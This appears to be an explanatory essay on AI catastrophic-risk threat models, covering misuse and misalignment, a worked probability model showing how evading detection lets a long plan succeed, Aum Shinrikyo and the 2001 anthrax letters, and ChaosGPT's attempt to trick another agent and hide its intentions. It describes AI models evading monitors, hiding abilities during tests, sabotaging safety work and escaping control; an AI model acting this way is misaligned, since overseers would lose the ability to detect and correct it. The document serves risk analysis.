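# Why a highly capable AI that can avoid detection could make biological weapons or seize a state

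## The argument and its premises

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with a destructive aim is dangerous only as far as it can carry that aim out. Suppose someone tells two AI models, one weak and one strong, to kill a great many people or take over a government. (A model is a program that learns from large amounts of data and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs.) The weak model makes a plan with gaps, makes mistakes it cannot repair, and leaves traces that a colleague, a bank or the police can follow. It probably fails at an early step, and if it gets further, somebody notices. The strong model makes a plan that runs for months, carries out each part reliably and adjusts when people react. Nobody who sees one part of the plan can tell what the whole is meant to do. It has a fair chance of succeeding, and by the time anyone recognises the plan, it may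 be too late to interfere.

Researchers, AI companies and legislators have all used some version of this contrast to describe when AI would become catastrophically dangerous. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone intends a catastrophe, either a person who uses a model or the model itself.
2. The person and the model together, or the model alone, have the skill for every step that leads to it.
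3. They have access to what the steps require.
4. They conceal the plan from anyone who could stop it, until stopping it is no longer possible.
5. The result is irreversible.

A catastrophe becomes likely if all five premises hold. If one fails, the plan stalls, somebody interrupts it, or the damage is small enough for a society to repair. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. The five premises are a template for a threat model, but the specific steps differ a good deal between making a biological weapon and seizing a state.

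A model's capability is what it can do if it tries, which takes more than knowledge. A model can have all the facts a plan depends on and still lack strategic competence, which is the ability to form a long plan, carry it out reliably and adapt it to what others will do. Developers have commercial reasons to build this competence. They increasingly sell models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools and little human help, and an agent that loses track of its task halfway through is a poor product.

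Access means the tools, accounts, permissions and physical resources a model can use. A model with expert knowledge of biology but no laboratory, money or human helpers cannot make a biological weapon. The people who deploy a model give it some access, and a capable model might obtain more for itself.

Whether a model can avoid detection depends on the oversight it faces, meaning the human and automated checks intended to notice and stop harmful behaviour by the model or its user. A model that could evade careless oversight might have no chance against thorough oversight. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Claude's developer Anthropic uses the term "covert capability" for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to judge and limit what the model does. Anthropic judged in the same report that the models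 it had at the time were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. When a human directs the plan, that person may do much of the hiding, with or without the model's advice.

The plan has to stay secret only until others can no longer stop it. For a disease that spreads from person to person, that may be soon after release. For a seizure of power, whether by humans or by an AI, it is once the plotters control the people and machines that could have resisted them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why irreversibility matters. Aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, but the lessons of an irreversible accident come too late. A model that hides its dangerous abilities during testing also undermines the evidence that might have given warning beforehand.

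### Misuse and misalignment

The first premise allows two sources of intent, and the argument runs differently for each. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the model as a tool. In misalignment, the model acts against what its developers intend or what a reasonable person would accept. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treated "malicious use" and "rogue AIs" as different sources of risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives each its own defence. Against misuse, the developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands through security, access restrictions and monitoring. Against misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model without harmful goals, and then limits what the model could do if the training failed. The companion page *Risk Areas* distinguishes the two only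 by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment.

The intent needs no explanation in the misuse case, since some people have wanted to commit mass murder. On this view, a lack of skill has held most of them back. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, and that AI assistants which multiplied the number would therefore multiply the risk. This assumes that the people who gained the ability would be as likely to want a pandemic as the specialists are, and that no other obstacle, such as getting materials or staying out of sight, would stop them.

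Uplift usually means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for uplift in chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of these weapons and use them with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Uplift is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that help from more recent models does not become part of the baseline.

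CB-1 is about how many people could cause a catastrophe, and CB-2 is about how severe a catastrophe a competent group could cause. Both thresholds measure skill, so a model could cross either one while the people it helped were still easy to catch.

Misalignment needs more explanation because it is less obvious why a model would intend harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, gives Anthropic's definition. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The computation need not be visible to anyone, and honest mistakes do not count.

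Zvi likes the definition but thinks the threat model Anthropic built on it is too narrow, because it focuses on harm the model intends. A model could also do great damage while pursuing some other goal. This seems right, and it affects how to read the first premise. A model that would disable a safeguard because it obstructs a task is not trying to cause a catastrophe, but it may need the same skill, access and concealment as a model that is. "Intends" therefore has to cover any model pursuing a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved, whether or not catastrophe is its aim.

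Whether a model would do such a thing depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when given the chance. A model might be able to sabotage its developer but never be inclined to, or be inclined to but lack the skill. Developers can therefore argue in several ways that a model is safe, and Stelling and colleagues list the usual ones. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but relies on safeguards to prevent it. In an alignment argument, the developer relies on the model being unlikely to try. Developers can also combine these arguments. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* weighed Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the safeguards around it before rating the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible.

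Inability is the easiest of these to establish, since a failed test is fairly good evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the model was trying. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic expects this in its policy, under which a case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and will later need restrictions on the model, monitoring, and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive. Covert capability makes that later evidence harder to trust. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its propensity, and if it can evade a monitor, a clean monitoring record is weak evidence too.

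The same policy's threshold for misalignment combines most of the five premises. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge, such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. Concealment and irreversibility are closely linked because much of what a misaligned model could do inside a company, such as tampering with the training of its successor, is fully reversible once someone finds it.

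Reducing the danger from a model's own intent can increase the danger from its user's. Making a model reliably do what its user wants makes it safer with a decent user, but also more useful to someone who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle leave misuse risk unchanged, and they look to robustness, control methods and above all good governance to offset the risk added by others.

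### Why misalignment risk rises with capability

Several writers argue that greater capability makes a model more dangerous by affecting other premises as well as the skill premise. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, expected more capable systems to do more harm when misaligned and to be harder to align. The fullest breakdown is *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, which Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research posted on 11 April 2025. It gives three reasons.

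Greenblatt argues that egregious misalignment becomes more likely as models become more capable. He means misalignment bad enough that a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them, without their detecting it or training it away. He ties this mainly to opaque reasoning, the thinking a model can do without writing it out in a form people can read. Opaque reasoning should generally improve as models do, although he admits that the relationship is not obvious. He also expects future capabilities to come increasingly from training on long tasks by trial and reward, and from designs in which a model passes information to itself in a form other than words. He thinks both make misalignment more likely.

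As models become more capable, people also use them more and trust them with more. Greenblatt wrote in his post that models at the time had little opportunity to do serious damage, mostly because they were not good enough to be worth using in high-stakes settings. Humans checked their work where errors could do real harm. He expected that companies would later run powerful models autonomously and on a massive scale because doing so would be very productive.

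Finally, a more capable model can do harm more easily. While working where the company deployed it, it is better able to weaken computer security slowly or sabotage safety research carefully. It also has a better chance of escaping the company's control, though better control techniques raise the capability needed to escape. After escaping, it would still have to take power from humans who are trying to keep it. Greenblatt stresses that takeover would remain hard for the AI even if the company were as reckless as possible and escape were very easy.

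These reasons support nearly all of the five premises. Egregious misalignment gives the AI intent, and the opaque reasoning behind it helps with concealment. Heavier use gives it access, and greater ability gives it skill and also helps with concealment. This is a good reason to be wary of estimating the risk by multiplying separate small probabilities for each premise. If one underlying variable makes all the premises more likely, they will tend to become true together.

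The mechanisms also interact. One commenter on the post argued that current models seem aligned partly because humans can still oversee them fairly well, both during and after training. As models become too capable for humans to oversee well, flaws in the oversight of training would produce misalignment. Another commenter questioned the line between access that humans grant and power that the AI takes. A middle manager can leave the chief executive little choice but to grant new powers, and an AI might do the same. Greenblatt accepted that there might be a spectrum but thought the distinction useful, since some cases are clear. The distinction may not matter much for the access premise, because a model can misuse permissions it obtained legitimately.

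Greenblatt attached numbers to his view, and called them guesses. They concern models that speed up AI research and development by a given factor:

| Effect of the models on AI research | Risk if basically unmitigated |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automated, with humans adding no substantial value | 25% |

A risk of 5% means a mixture of possible bad outcomes that one would be willing to trade for a 5% chance of an AI takeover, so the percentages are not quite probabilities of takeover. "Basically unmitigated" means that the company takes whatever precautions are useful for other reasons but makes no specific effort against egregious misalignment that isn't obvious. The figures assume models with roughly the properties Greenblatt thought most likely. He described the figures as very uncertain and sensitive to what the models turn out to be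 like.

These figures are one person's guesses from April 2025, so the way the risk grows between levels is more informative than the exact numbers. The risk grows twentyfold between the first level and the second, and a hundredfold between the first and the last, so on this view most of the danger arrives late and perhaps quickly. Greenblatt expected egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk became large, because a misaligned model would for some time lack the ability and the access to do much about it. If models kept reasoning in text that people can read, he was less sure of that order and thought the risk would be substantially lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.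 That is below Greenblatt's lowest level if the two measures are comparable, which is uncertain.

### A plan of twenty steps

An example with invented numbers helps show how skill and concealment combine. No one has measured these numbers for any real plan. In this example, an actor, human or AI, has to complete 20 steps. On each attempt at a step, overseers catch the actor with probability *c*, which ends the plan. If they don't, the attempt succeeds with probability *s*.

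Suppose first that any failure is final. The chance of completing a step is (1 − *c*)*s*, so the chance of finishing a 20-step plan is ((1 − *c*)*s*)^20. An actor with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection at each step would finish about 4% of the time. With the same odds per step, a five-step plan would succeed 46% of the time. The low odds therefore come largely from the number of steps, and an actor with a short route to the same harm would not face them.

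Now suppose that an unnoticed failure costs nothing and the actor may try again. Call the chance of eventually completing a step *p*. Either the attempt goes unnoticed and succeeds, or it goes unnoticed and fails and the actor is back at the start of the step, so *p* = (1 − *c*)*s* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)*p*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − *c*)*s* / (1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)),

and the chance of finishing is *p*^20. The results for two levels of skill and two of detection are these:

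| Success per attempt (*s*) | Detection per attempt (*c*) | Finishes, no retries | Finishes, free retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 4% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 29% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 74% | 90% |

Without retries, skill matters more than concealment. Starting from 4%, cutting failures to a tenth raises the total to 29%, while cutting detection to a tenth raises it only to 11%. With unlimited retries, concealment matters more. Cutting detection to a tenth then raises the total from 32% to 89%, while the same cut in failures raises it only to 35%. Even an actor who never failed would reach only 36%, because only detection can stop the plan, and skill helps only by reducing the number of attempts that could be detected. An actor who fails half the time but has only a 0.5% chance of being caught on each attempt finishes 82% of the time with retries and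 about one time in a million without them.

Concealment can therefore make up for a lack of skill, up to a point, because a model would not have to be superhumanly reliable to complete a long plan if its failures went unnoticed and it could keep trying. By the same figures, even a slightly higher chance of detection helps the defender, since with retries an increase from 0.5% to 5% per attempt makes the plan likely to fail rather than succeed.

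The calculation rests on assumptions that real plans would not fully meet. It treats the steps as independent, but an overseer who misses one kind of behaviour will probably miss it again, which makes a whole plan likelier to succeed than the formula implies for the same average rates. On the other hand, a suspicious failure may put overseers on alert, so that *c* rises from one attempt to the next. Retrying also usually takes resources. A program searching for a software flaw needs few, but other steps can use up materials, money or the patience of accomplices. Some steps allow no second attempt, because a botched attack or a failed seizure of power exposes the plan.

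### The argument in law

A federal executive order and a California law have each covered the dangers in this argument without requiring them to occur together. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 30 October 2023, defined a class of powerful models by their ability at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples, which were making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) called all three risks "somewhat speculative" at the time, but noted early signs of such abilities. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according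 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a similar list, and took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes information that is already public in substantially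 similar form, which makes this a rough legal version of uplift. Its threshold is far lower than Anthropic's, whose policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if, outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. They must report within 15 days of discovering the deception, so the requirement does not reach deception that goes undetected.

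## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Past attempts to kill with biological agents, made without AI, give some idea of whether attackers are held back by a lack of skill and the difficulty of avoiding detection. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years to work, but its biological programme killed nobody. The other effort was the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and senators in 2001, which killed five people.

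### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks the last change resulted from the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult ran 25 candidates and won no seats.

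Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wanted to know how such a group makes weapons. He told Vice that the debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been hypothetical, even though this group had actually tried. In *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study for CNAS, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on letters and interviews with six members, several of them under sentence of death. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most and could not be recorded, and the man who had run the biological programme did not talk to the team. The second edition corrected the first on how much nerve agent the cult's factory had produced. The study is still the best account available, because the Japanese police had concentrated on the chemical attacks and, as far as Bleek could tell, nobody had questioned the leading members closely about the biological ones.

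The 1990 campaign cost the cult about $7 million and briefly threatened its finances, but it could still pay for several weapons programmes. Its inner circle included a physicist, a medical doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, a gifted chemist named Masami Tsuchiya, and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology who ran the biological work. The cult had drawn them in through yoga and religion, not violence. Its violence grew by stages. It first concealed an accidental death, then murdered a member who wanted to leave, and later murdered a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Nakagawa took part in the last murders and was distressed afterwards. Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that later violence did not trouble him.

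In 1990 cult members drove trucks past the Japanese parliament, Narita airport, two US naval bases and other targets, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the substance and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa later said the releases could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as no attack, since the substance was not what the cult thought it was. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax and again harmed no one, though some birds and pets near one of its buildings may have died.

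### Why the biological work failed

Danzig and colleagues are not certain where the biological work went wrong, and neither were the cult's leaders. Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. He also calls the failure overdetermined. Even with a dangerous form, he thinks, the cult would probably have failed at production or, if not there, at spreading the product without poisoning its own members.

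The cult lacked the right people, according to Danzig and colleagues. It had plenty of money and little trouble getting information or materials. But Endo had trained on viruses, the programme used bacteria, and his knowledge of bacteria seems to have been mostly theoretical. A government or a company would advertise for a specialist. A group hiding a weapons programme can't do that, so the cult gave the job to whichever trusted follower seemed closest to qualified. Fear of discovery also led it to build equipment that it could have bought, and the homemade versions leaked, clogged and caught fire. The twenty-step example treated skill and detection as independent, but Aum's secrecy greatly reduced its skill, so lowering the chance of detection also lowered the chance of success.

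Secrecy also made it hard to learn from failure. When a release had no effect, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria, and the cult could not ask an outsider who was right. Endo's standing rested largely on his religious attainments and fund-raising, so his programme continued despite its results. Tsuchiya was better at his job but held a low rank, and he lost an argument over method to colleagues who, he said, knew nothing about chemistry. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Retrying unnoticed therefore helps only an actor who has some chance of success each time or learns from each failure. Even forty attempts are unlikely to succeed if the chance of success at one step stays close to zero.

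The cult could keep trying after its failures because the police largely left it alone. Investigators found an Aum badge at the murdered lawyer's home and did little about it. When neighbours complained of a foul smell during one of the anthrax releases, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Even this weak policing set the programmes back. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The visit about the smell ended that release. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not deter such a group but can disrupt it badly. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a small rise in the chance of detection greatly reduced the odds of finishing.

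These cases give less reason to hope that anyone would understand the whole plan in time. An observer who saw only Aum's nuclear efforts, which included prospecting for uranium, would have thought the group bizarre and basically harmless, while one who saw only its chemical programme would have thought it formidable. The argument is that a strong AI's plan would be hard to understand in the same way, and Aum's was hard to understand even though its plotters were often careless.

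### The chemical attacks

The chemical programme succeeded where the biological one did not. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in an attempt to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News' *Study*. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital for treatment. (Counts of the dead vary by one or so between sources.)

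Danzig and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Tsuchiya was a far better chemist than Endo was a microbiologist, and the engineering knowledge needed for chemical production is more widespread. A chemist can also find out quickly whether a product is any good, whereas Endo's team never knew what it had produced. As a rule of thumb, they say, a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. Plotters have to stay hidden throughout, so the weapons that take longer to make require longer concealment as well as more skill.

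The toll in Tokyo could have been much higher. The cult had destroyed purer sarin some months earlier because it feared a search, and it rushed the batch for the subway because it expected a raid. Nakagawa believed that the cult would have achieved mass production with a few more years. Danzig and colleagues read Aum's failures as a warning, because the cult kept returning to these weapons despite accidents, bad management and long interruptions until something worked. Bleek reports, however, that Asahara came to suspect American officials of exaggerating the threat of bioterrorism so that groups like his would waste their time on it.

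Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons effort failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult. If ineptitude was the main cause, a better-organised group might succeed, though it too would fail if the task is very hard.

### The anthrax letters

The American letters began a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They went to NBC News, the New York Post and two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

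The FBI's task force spent seven years and more than 600,000 hours investigating who had sent the anthrax letters, and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents, according to KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011). Investigators first tried to build a case against Steven Hatfill, an expert on biological warfare, then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked in the same military laboratory. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Ivins denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the investigation and concluded that he had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Newsday's *AP source* reported that, according to newly released FBI documents, Ivins's career was close to failure when the letters were sent, and his work gained new importance as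 the country responded to them.

No court ever tested this conclusion, and the scientific part of it was weaker than the FBI had suggested. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the laboratory evidence. The National Academies' *Science alone does not establish source of anthrax used in 2001 mailings* gives the committee's main finding in its title. According to Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, the committee said that the FBI had overstated the evidence linking the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Ivins controlled. This does not clear Ivins, because the FBI's case also rested on other evidence. The Justice Department stood by its conclusion and replied that the laboratory work had given investigators a critical lead. Ivins's family and some of his friends continued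 to insist that he was innocent.

Whether Ivins was guilty matters little to the question of concealment, because either way the attacker stayed hidden for as long as the plan required, although the attack came to light within weeks. If Ivins was guilty, he avoided indictment for almost seven years during one of the largest investigations in American history, and if he was innocent, the real culprit has avoided it for even longer.

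The question of skill depends more on whether the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters. If he did, one experienced specialist did what a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars could not, which strongly supports the idea that skill is the main obstacle. But Ivins also worked with anthrax in his job, while Aum was afraid even to order dangerous organisms from a supplier in case somebody traced the purchase. The comparison therefore cannot separate skill from access, and a novice with a brilliant adviser would have the skill but not the access.

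Two cases are also a very small and probably skewed sample. Aum's 1990 attacks became known only because the cult later killed people with sarin and its members confessed. A smaller group that tried, failed and gave up might have left no trace, so nobody can work out what share of attempts succeed. Neither attacker used a disease that spreads easily from person to person. The harm stopped with the people the letters exposed, so these cases barely test the fifth premise, irreversibility.

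### Why ability and motive rarely meet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there are so few cases because large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, which may be negatively correlated. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning to the world. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers usually has none of these. Exceptions are rare, and Amodei counts both Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo among them. An AI model that could guide anyone through the work would break the correlation, because it would give the "disturbed loner" a trained virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons not to use it.

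This changes the earlier estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, who assumed that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of their 30,000 specialists would want to cause one. The expected number of dangerous people is then 0.03. Now suppose that AI gives the same ability to 30 million people from the general population, and that one in 100,000 of them would want to use it. The expected number rises to 300. The number of able people has grown a thousandfold and the number of dangerous people ten-thousandfold, so a proportional estimate would be too low by a factor of ten.

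Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is awkward for Amodei's view that people able to carry out an attack tend to lack the motive. He replies in a footnote that where an attack is difficult, those who succeed must be able people, whatever the correlation in the general population. That is fair, but Aum raises a different problem, because its scientists were able people who acquired the motive after they joined. A correlation between stable careers and peaceful intentions offers less protection if an organisation can recruit people with stable careers and change their intentions. Amodei also makes a minor mistake in these footnotes when he calls Endo the leader of Aum and says he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. Endo led only the biological programme, and Danzig and colleagues found that resources were the one thing it did not lack.

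Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few people might choose to carry out a biological attack, even if a model made it possible for many more. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, would take months of patient work, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He adds that mass murderers tend to copy one another, so serial killing was common in one period and mass shooting in another, though no change in technology explains the shift. Past predictions give this objection some support. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American figures, most notoriously the political scientist Graham Allison, predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Allison made his forecast after the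 anthrax letters, and no biological attack on that scale followed.

Amodei accepts the point but considers it weak protection. The kinds of violence that attract people change over time, and some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even an extremely rare motive needs to occur only once. He doubts an attack would come as soon as one became widely possible, but he expects a serious risk to build up over a few years and millions of people. His position seems reasonable for a disease that could kill millions, though it depends on the model actually supplying the ability to carry out an attack.

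### Knowledge that text does not carry

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, doubts that it would, because she thinks weapons work depends on hands-on knowledge and organisation, which text can't transfer. People often call this hands-on knowledge tacit knowledge, meaning what someone can do but could not fully write down. A beginner following good instructions may not notice when something looks wrong, because they have never seen the work done correctly.

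Aum's record fits this objection well. The cult failed even though it had the published information it wanted and its leading scientists had more education than the people with "basic technical training" whom Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, describes. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) asked why a group with such resources, dedication and motivation had not succeeded. Danzig answered at the launch of his study that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek also puts great weight on tacit knowledge. On this view, a model that gave Aum more text would have added to what the cult already had plenty of.

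Amodei agrees that practical know-how matters and that nobody could get all of it from a search engine. But he worries that a model, unlike a document, could work with a person of average ability over weeks or months, using their account of what happened to help fix what went wrong, much as technical support helps someone who cannot repair a computer. He cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

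Aum's history supports this reply more strongly than Amodei claims. Much of what the cult lacked was a competent second opinion it could get without exposing itself. A capable model could provide one. The cult would not have to recruit it and trust it with the secret, as it would a human specialist, and the model would have no religious rank to protect when an attack failed. To that extent, AI would ease the conflict between secrecy and skill that held Aum back, and would help with some of the organisational failures as well as the technical ones.

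A model's help would be limited if it could not see the work, because it would depend on what its user reported, and Aum's members often did not know what they had made. Asahara could also have overruled a model as easily as his subordinates overruled Tsuchiya. The company that runs the model might notice what the user is asking and discover the plot. If the FBI was right that Ivins acted alone, the letters suggest that an attacker may not need much organisation. But Ivins had spent years working with anthrax, and the loner in Amodei's argument would have to get that practice from a model.

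## ChaosGPT, a weak model told to destroy humanity

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous user posted a video of an AI agent called ChaosGPT trying to destroy humanity. The user had adapted it from Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that let a language model work without waiting for a person's next instruction. Auto-GPT broke a goal into smaller tasks and prompted the model again after each one. According to NDTV, ChaosGPT's five goals were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. The user also turned on "continuous mode" so that the agent would keep going until it achieved its goals. NDTV reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, though The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* names the weaker GPT-3.5.

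### What the agent did

ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and call on other AI agents. In the first video, it began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract people interested in such weapons. It then asked a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming. When that failed, it went back to searching Google. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT's account had posted two tweets and had 19 followers.

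A second video followed within about a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reports that the agent set aside nuclear war and turned to manipulation, which it described as more achievable. It wrote that destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have, and that Twitter would let it manipulate people "while attempting to conceal my true intentions". It then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with hashtags about domination and control. Its next step was to research manipulation techniques. The Decoder noted that its plan also called for keeping the manipulation legal. The account had about 2,600 followers at the time, and its tweets got fewer than a hundred likes each.

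ChaosGPT met only the first of the five premises. It was pursuing a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved, although its user may have wanted only an amusing video and no deaths. It had very little of the skill needed. It found out about the Tsar Bomba with one search but could not work out how to obtain a bomb. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* commented that agents of this kind struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes, and that ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. It had access only to a search engine, a few software tools and a Twitter account. Its activity was not concealed either, since it printed its reasons for every action on the screen and its user put the recording on YouTube.

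ChaosGPT fits the description of a weak model that fails at an early step. It is a poor test of oversight because the agent failed before anyone had a reason to interfere. The Center for AI Safety drew a lesson about people instead. If someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask for that harm, and in this case someone asked almost as soon as the tool existed.

### How task length has grown

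The AI agents of 2026, some of which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, are far more capable than ChaosGPT was. The best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Human working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

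In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That trend implies a horizon of about five minutes in spring 2023, when ChaosGPT appeared. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

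| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of spring 2023 | (implied by the trend) | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

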